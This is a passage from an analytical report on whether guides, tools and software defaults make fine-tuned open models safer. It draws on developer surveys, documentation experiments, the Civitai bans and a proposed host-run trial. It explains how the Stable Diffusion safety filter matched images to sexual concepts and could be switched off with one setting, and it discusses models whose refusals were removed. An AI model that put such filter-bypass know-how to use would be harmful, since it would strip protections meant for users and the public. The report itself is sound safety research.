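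All of these answers are self-reported, and people tend to describe their work as more careful than it is. "Testing" can also involve very little. One developer who was interviewed picked some questions at random and checked whether the model's answers were safe. Others had a language model grade the answers, and one of them sent low-scoring answers to people for review. A developer using any of these methods could truthfully tick "regularly" in the survey, but probably only the more thorough methods would detect a rise in harmful responses from 2% to 9%.

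Developers also seem to do less about safety before training than after it. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees mentioned testing their models for safety, but only five mentioned reading about a model's risks when choosing it. Eight relied on the reputation of the company that supplied the model. That is reasonable for a model that comes straight from a provider with a good safety record, but the provider's reputation is weak evidence that a version fine-tuned by a stranger is safe.

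Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the most widely felt obstacles, each averaging 4.26 out of 5. Developers therefore complain about missing information but give low priority to writing it down for others. This makes sense if the work of writing it down benefits strangers rather than the writer. One interviewee valued documentation partly for its disclaimers, which could shift the blame if something went wrong.

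Vague rules were also a problem. In the survey, 79% agreed that safety policies were hard to interpret. One developer's company banned "untrusted" software libraries without defining the term, which left staff to decide for themselves. Two interviews weakly suggest that precise, binding rules can change routine behaviour in a way that general advice may not. One interviewee, at a large company, had to encrypt datasets before moving them. The other, in a small team, described only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data should stay in the office.

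To compare developers' concerns with real failures, Gao and colleagues sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. A case could belong to more than one category. About half (50.3%) involved unreliable models, 32.4% harmful or biased output, 30.9% careless or unintended use, and 27.7% malicious use. Fine-tuning data was involved in only 7.6%.

The frequent failures can't establish that developers' precautions fall short, though the researchers take them as a sign of it. The people they surveyed may not have built any of the systems involved. The database also doesn't show how many systems caused no harm, and its cases include self-driving cars as well as chatbots. The low figure for fine-tuning data doesn't mean that developers worry about it too much, because journalists can see what a chatbot told a customer but can rarely find out what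 its maker trained it on.

The survey offers evidence about the second and third steps, whether developers understand the help and whether they act on it. It suggests that many respondents take some precautions voluntarily, but it cannot show whether they do so because of a guide or whether the precautions made any model safer.

### Experiments with better guidance

A few researchers have changed the guidance and watched what people did. Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML, which shows a model card beside the code while a developer works on a model. It lists the recommended sections, explains each one when the developer points at it, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the developer exports the card.

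The study randomly assigned 16 people with experience sharing models to work with or without the tool. Everyone received a project with an incomplete model card that contained three planted errors. They spent about 20 minutes choosing a model and improving its card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the card to match.

Three of the eight people with DocML added a discussion of ethics, for example by noting that the model used race as an input. None of the eight without it did. With groups this small, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five. People with the tool fixed nine of 24 planted errors in total and those without it fixed ten, so the tool didn't help people correct the card.

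This experiment reaches the third step, but the action it measured was writing, and nobody measured whether the models became safer. The researchers had also told both groups about model cards just beforehand, and they warn that the result is only weak evidence about prompts in everyday work. Five of the eight people with the tool wrote nothing about ethics, even though an explanation was on the screen and a researcher was recording them.

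Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to spare developers most of the writing by drafting a risk report from a model's description. The program finds the model cards of similar models, collects the risks and remedies they mention, and adds relevant cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model then adapts this material to the new model and to particular uses, and the program ranks the risks by how many uses they affect.

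In the first study, 50 developers each wrote an email asking a manager to approve a chatbot for screening job applicants. They used either the risk section of the model's original card or a RiskRAG report, then looked at the other kind of report for a second model. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated RiskRAG 4.08 for clear ways to reduce risks, compared with 3.08 for the original cards, and 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference in how easy the reports were to understand or how relevant they were to the task. Overall, 74% of the developers preferred RiskRAG.

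These ratings are only indirect evidence of the second step, understanding, because people may like a report without learning much from it. The participants were also all men under 40 living in the United States.

The second study came closer to testing how people choose a model. Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media company, once for describing photographs and once for producing subtitles. Participants first chose using short technical descriptions and explained why. They then read about a real failure, such as software that labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", along with a risk report on each model, and could change their choice. Each participant had ordinary model cards for one task and RiskRAG reports for the other.

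Three of the researchers scored the explanations. After reading RiskRAG reports, developers identified more risks, suggested more remedies and justified their choice better. Designers also identified more risks and gave better arguments. The media professionals' explanations improved too, but the difference could have been due to chance.

RiskRAG had a much smaller effect on developers' choices. With RiskRAG, 82% of developers changed their first choice, compared with 76% after reading ordinary cards, a difference of about two people. Developers' confidence fell after both kinds of report. It fell more with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. 58% of developers preferred RiskRAG, a majority small enough that it could be due to chance.

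Three quarters of developers switched models after reading an ordinary card, so information about risks may influence people when they stop to read it. However, everyone also read about a shocking failure at the same point, and no group saw the failure without a report. The researchers had chosen pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so switching didn't indicate a better decision.

The study only just reaches the third step, because it recorded a choice made in a survey. RiskRAG also works from descriptions without running the model, so it can warn that models of this type sometimes produce harmful answers but can't detect that a particular fine-tuned model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

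Liang and colleagues tested documentation on the live Hugging Face site. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and averaged nearly 600 words. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They estimated the effect as

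effect = change in downloads with new cards − change in downloads without them

In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (with a range of uncertainty from about 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because the comparison models and the second batch went through the same holiday.

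If the rise in downloads in the second batch was real, model makers have a selfish reason to write good cards. But more downloads don't show that anyone read about the models' limits or used the models more carefully.

Computer security offers indirect evidence about warnings, because programmers often write code that works but is insecure. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues gave 53 programmers tasks that involved encryption. Some used a software library that pointed out insecure choices as they worked and suggested safer ones, and 73% of those who received this advice fixed their code. In a 2017 study of 20 computer science students, Naiakshina and colleagues found that no student stored passwords securely without being told to. These results suggest that developers respond to a specific warning at the moment they make a mistake, and may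 not think of security without one. But a programmer can often replace a weak encryption method by editing a line or two. Someone who learns that fine-tuning may have damaged a model has to find tests, run them, interpret the results and perhaps train the model again, so a warning about fine-tuning would probably persuade fewer people to act.

### Why downloads of guard models do not measure use

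Filters are the most widely available ready-made tool, but there is very little evidence on how many developers use them. Seven of the 16 people Gao and colleagues interviewed filtered their models' inputs or outputs. One used Llama Guard, and another wrote simple rules that removed private details from the text. The researchers didn't ask their 86 survey respondents about filters, because they included a practice in the survey only if at least half of the interviewees had mentioned it.

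Download counts are a poor substitute for data on how much developers use guard models. Hugging Face publishes a count for every model, but it counts requests for certain files, not people or products. If one developer's automatic test starts on 50 fresh computers a day and downloads a guard model each time, it would produce 1,500 downloads in a 30-day month, even if the guard never checked a customer's message. A large company could download the same model once, store it on its own servers, and check a million messages a day.

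A download also doesn't show what the developer did next. Researchers download guard models to grade other models' answers, as many fine-tuning studies do. A developer might try a guard, find that it blocks too many harmless questions, and remove it. Another might leave it running with a threshold so high that it almost never blocks anything. Hugging Face's count leaves out copies on other sites and guards that customers use through a cloud service, so it can be too low as well as too high.

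Researchers could get better evidence by testing a random sample of public chatbots built on open models. They could send each chatbot the same harmful and harmless requests, then ask its developers what protections they had installed, since a refusal might come from either the model or a filter. Companies that host models could also report how many of their customers' applications run a guard on live traffic, although these reports would not cover people who run models on private computers.

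### What defaults can do

Model cards are a rare large-scale test of whether developers keep what their software gives them by default. Liang and colleagues found that only 639 of 32,111 cards had a section on environmental impact, such as carbon emissions from training. Hugging Face's automatic training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, appear to have generated 542 of those sections. Without these tools, about 0.3% of cards would have had one.

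A heading in a template seems to achieve little if a busy developer still has to write the text beneath it. The template's risk section had a heading and a request for information, and tens of thousands of people published their models without replacing that request. The training tools, however, could fill in the emissions section because they could estimate the figure themselves.

This comparison favours safety tools that run the tests and report the results automatically. A training program could run a few hundred harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning and put both sets of results on the card. That would take some computing time but no extra knowledge, and the developer would see any rise in harmful responses without looking for it. Maya would still have to judge the answers herself. The emissions figures show only that a default can get information onto a page. Liang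 and colleagues hope this makes developers more aware of their models' carbon footprint, but they did not test whether anyone trained a model differently as a result.

Training software already has default settings that affect safety, though its makers probably chose them for speed and performance. These defaults include the size of each training step and the number of examples in a batch, which influenced how much safety the models lost in Qi and colleagues' first experiments. Changing the defaults could make models safer even when developers never read a guide, although the best values vary with the model and the task.

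The image generator Stable Diffusion is a warning about how long a safety default can last. Stability AI and its academic partners released the model in August 2022 with a filter that was on by default. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out how it operated in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter converted each finished image into a list of numbers that represented its content, and compared this list with stored lists for 17 forbidden concepts. It blocked the image if, for any of them,

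cos(image, concept) > cut-off

All 17 concepts concerned sexual content, so the filter did not check for violence or gore. The filter replaced blocked images with black ones in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software for running the model.

Anyone could switch the filter off by changing one setting. Diffusers then displayed a reminder about the licence and kept running. Users soon shared instructions for doing this, and some built their own programs for running the model. One of the most popular, Stable Diffusion web UI, did not apply the filter by default, so people who installed it got an unfiltered model without choosing to remove the filter. A default therefore protects people only while they use the software that sets it, and anyone can write different software to run a model with open weights.

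Nobody knows what share of users kept the filter on, because they chose their settings on their own computers. The case is also a poor guide to what companies would do. People making images at home were removing a restriction on themselves, whereas Maya would want a filter that restricts her chatbot's users. She might still turn it off if it kept blocking ordinary questions about doses.

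## Whether harmful adaptation has fallen

Nobody knows whether adapted models are safer than they were a few years ago, or whether they hurt fewer people. These are the last two of the five steps by which guides and tools could reduce harm, and they have the least evidence. To measure a change, researchers would have to test comparable samples of adapted models in different years, but each published audit describes one selection of models at one time.

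### What researchers usually measure

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how people test tools for building AI responsibly, such as checklists, documentation templates and software that measures bias. They chose 27 tools of varied types from 243 found in late 2022, and read 37 publications about those 27. Most of the evaluations dealt with usability, or how easily people could use the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which using a tool causes its intended result.

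A tool can be easy to use without changing what developers release. A developer might fill in a risk form in ten minutes, say it was clear, and release the same model as before. In many of the evaluations, participants tried a tool alone on a public dataset, such as US census records. At work, they might need a manager to approve the extra time and colleagues to act on the results.

Berman and colleagues also separate effectiveness from efficacy, which is whether something can work under ideal conditions. Most experiments on safer fine-tuning measure efficacy.

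Berman and colleagues picked the 37 tools for variety, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. Their search is also old. A newer review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar picture. It covers 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments.

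Deng and colleagues found that companies now use more of these tools, but wider use does not guarantee better results. In one study they cite, people ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development.

Both reviews cover responsible AI in general, without focusing on fine-tuning. There seems to be no published field trial in which researchers gave some developers guidance or a tool for safe fine-tuning, gave others nothing, and tested the models both groups released. A company could have run one privately.

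### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

Without a trial, the closest substitute is a natural experiment, in which researchers compare outcomes before and after a change they did not control. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, made several such changes in 2024 and 2025.

In August 2024, Civitai banned bounties, which are paid requests to other users, for depictions of real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They found 323 that asked for depictions of real people, and such requests continued after the ban. Civitai's notice that only non-sexual images of real people were allowed appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests for real people, but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58%).

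Hawkins and colleagues pointed out that Civitai's policy covered only what visitors could see on the site, so a model that could make sexual images of a real person was still allowed if its page showed no such images.

Civitai then made several changes within about a month. On 23 April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people, and made that content harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). In May it banned models of real people altogether, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). It also stopped taking card payments on 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Users had been buying the site's currency by card to generate images, so losing card payments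 could have reduced activity even without a ban.

#### What moved elsewhere

People quickly copied models to other sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models on eight sites whose makers advertised the models for purposes the major hosts prohibit or restrict. The largest monthly jump came in April 2025. Almost half of that month's models were Civitai models that appeared on an archive called CivArchive on 24 April, the day after the new rules.

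Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the rules may have influenced where developers published. But every model they found on CivArchive was a copy or a link from another site, so the archive may have imported a large batch that day without thousands of developers leaving Civitai.

They also found that the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is weak evidence that the April rules failed, because it compares only two months, and models that Civitai deleted before the researchers collected their data are probably missing from both counts. The figures are also of very little use for judging the ban on real people, which came late in May. Only 935 of the 23,947 models were for depicting real people. More than a third were labelled as infringing intellectual property, often by copying fictional characters.

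The evidence on the May ban is more direct. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 33,804 add-ons on Civitai in January 2025 that the site had flagged as depicting real people. The known uploads to Hugging Face amount to about 15% of that earlier supply. The rest could be on other sites or people's own computers, or they may no longer exist.

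Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. For its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent the company a list of models that broke this rule. Hugging Face removed only some of them and had not banned the most prolific uploaders.

Other studies confirm that deleted models can remain available. Civitai had removed 997 of the 8,318 models that Wang and colleagues found on CivArchive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 63.0% of the explicit models that users of the forum 4chan shared through one archive had disappeared from their original host at least once. Neither figure is a survival rate, which would require listing everything a host had deleted and checking how much of it people could still download. People who share links to an archive are likely to choose models that are no longer available elsewhere,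 which would raise the 63.0%.

#### What the changes cannot show

None of this shows whether people made fewer sexual images of real people after the ban. Someone who once found these models by browsing Civitai now has to find an archive of them, and some people will not bother. Others will have downloaded what they wanted before the ban.

The available measures of activity are too rough to show whether harmful adaptation has fallen. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in the sharing of models and related tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban, and calls this "possible displacement". Its monthly figures for image requests begin on 9 June, so they can't show whether demand on the forum was higher or lower before the ban. A May 2026 search, described in an updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and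 Hugging Face under terms such as "realistic", "girl" and "undress". Many of these may be harmless, and there is no matching search from before the ban.

A better study would have tracked the use of models of real people and models of other subjects on Civitai, starting several months before the ban. The loss of card payments should have affected both groups, so a larger fall in the use of models of real people would suggest that the ban had an effect. The study would also have had to track use on other sites.

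Even a real fall in the number of specialised models might prevent less harm than it seems to. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models they had found, together with the 18 general-purpose models they were built on. An automatic judge scored the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07, and the specialised ones averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they were made for, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommended. For much violent or sexual content, someone who loses a specialised model can use a general one that produces nearly as harmful images. A general model is a much poorer substitute for one trained on photographs of a classmate, because it has not been trained on that person's face.

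### Why more altered models would not mean that education had failed

The number of models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed has risen, but guidance for careless developers was never likely to stop the people who make them. The number also depends on how easy it is to remove the safeguards. 10a Labs found that the average number of such models produced each month rose from about 89 to 338 after an easier tool appeared in late 2025.

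The number of accidentally unsafe models could also rise even if guidance was working. Suppose developers publish 100,000 derived models in one year and 10% are unsafe by accident. The next year they publish 200,000, and better guidance cuts the share to 8%. The number of unsafe models rises from 10,000 to 16,000, but without the guidance it would have been 20,000.

A fall would be equally hard to interpret, because developers might have switched to an original model whose refusals survive fine-tuning better, or stopped publishing their work. To tell whether the guidance had an effect, researchers need to know what similar developers did without it.

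### What a guide and a default could achieve

A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 unsafe derived models became unsafe by accident, and a safer fine-tuning method fixes 70% of the models it is used on. If 10% of developers see a guide to the method and half of those follow it, about 21 models would be fixed. If training software applies the method by default and 90% of developers leave it on, about 378 would be fixed.

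| | Guide | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Accidentally unsafe models | 600 | 600 |
| Developer sees the guide, or has the method switched on | 60 | 600 |
| Developer follows the guide, or keeps the default | 30 | 540 |
| Models fixed | 21 | 378 |
| Fall in all unsafe models | 2.1% | 37.8% |

The default reduces the number of unsafe models by 18 times as much as the guide because it reaches 90% of the accidental cases instead of 5%. As long as the share of unsafe models that are accidental and the method's effectiveness are the same for both, changing either one changes the size of the reductions but not this ratio. If only 20% of unsafe models were accidental, the guide would reduce the total by 0.7% and the default by 12.6%.

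Every input to this calculation is an assumption. Nobody has measured the accidental share or knows how many developers would keep such a default. The calculation also assumes that all developers use software that includes the default. If only half did, the fall would be 18.9%.

It also assumes that developers who see the guide are typical. People who look for safety advice may already take precautions, in which case the guide would fix fewer than 21 models. But a developer who reads a guide can write safety examples that suit the product, which might work better than the general ones in a default. Developers might also switch the default off most often where it causes over-refusal.

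Deliberate removal of safety defaults stays constant in both cases, which is reasonable because people who want an unsafe model can switch them off. Of the 1,141 complete models (not add-ons) in Wang and colleagues' collection, only 45 included the standard safety filter for image models, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

The calculation counts every model equally, so fixing 378 models that nobody uses would look like a success.

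The guide's main weakness is that few people see it. Harmful adaptation would fall by only 4.2% if everyone who saw the guide followed it, but by 21% if every developer saw it and half followed it. A warning that developers cannot miss might therefore achieve much more than a better-written guide on a provider's website.

### A trial that a host could run

A host such as Hugging Face could test this directly, because it sees developers when they download a model and again when they publish what they made from it. The trial could work like this:

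1. The host randomly assigns developers' accounts to three groups. One sees the site as it is now. Another sees a short warning, before downloading a model or starting a training job, that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, with a link to a test. The third uses the host's training tool with safety examples added by default and a visible switch to turn them off.
2. Before the trial begins, the researchers publish their definition of "unsafe". For example, a model might count as unsafe if it answers at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests than the model it came from.
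3. For several months the host leaves the warning and the default unchanged, and collects the derived models that each group publishes.
4. Testers who do not know which group a model belongs to send every model the same harmful and harmless requests. People check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions.
5. The researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, including developers who ignored the warning or switched off the default. Leaving those developers out would make the help look more effective than it is.

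The number of models needed depends on the size of the effect. If p₁ is the share of unsafe models without help and p₂ the share with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The trial needs about 855 models in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 24%.

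That is close to what the assumptions above predict for a warning that everyone in the group sees, which would reduce the share from 30% to 23.7%. The default would reduce it to 18.7%, which a trial could detect with about 220 models per group. If only one developer in ten noticed the warning, the share would fall to 29.4%, and the trial would need more than 80,000 models per group.

The formula treats each model as independent, but one developer's models tend to resemble each other. The host could allow for this by testing one randomly chosen model from each account. A large host should still have enough models to test after leaving out copies that only convert a model to another format.

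A warning might also persuade some developers not to publish a model that failed its test. The share of published models that are unsafe would not reflect this success, so the researchers should also compare the number of unsafe models per 1,000 accounts in each group.

#### Consent

The host could tell all users that it runs safety experiments, let them opt out, have an independent ethics board approve the plan, and explain the details afterwards. Describing the trial fully in advance would alert the developers who were supposed to receive no warning. Withholding the warning from one group is easier to defend because most developers receive none now. But if testers find that a medical chatbot recommends lethal doses, the host should record the result for the trial and then immediately tell the chatbot's developer.

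The host should be more open about the default than about the warning, because the default changes what developers are building. It should tell developers in the default group that the training tool adds refusals to their data.

#### Spillover

Developers talk to each other and reuse each other's models. Someone who sees the warning might post it on a forum that the comparison group reads. A developer in that group might also start from a model that the default has already made safer. Either would make the warning or the default look less effective than it is.

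Assigning whole organisations to a group would keep colleagues in the same group, and testing only models made directly from a provider's original would exclude most inherited effects. It is harder to stop information spreading between groups through forum posts. The host could show the warning for some model families and not others, since developers are more likely to talk to others who work with the same family. But there are few large families, and they differ in how easily they lose their refusals, so the result would be less certain.

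#### Private models

The host can't test models that stay on developers' own servers, as Maya's might, but it could offer a program that developers run there themselves and that sends back only the scores. The developers who agreed to run it would probably be more careful than average, and those who had seen the warning might be more willing to agree, which would bias the comparison.

The trial would also measure only as far as the fourth step, safer models. Serious injuries are too rare, and too seldom traced to a particular model, for a trial of a few thousand models to detect a difference. Companies that run models for customers could get closer to the fifth step by reporting how often each group's models gave dangerous answers in real conversations. They would need to protect users' privacy and would still not know what people did with the answers.
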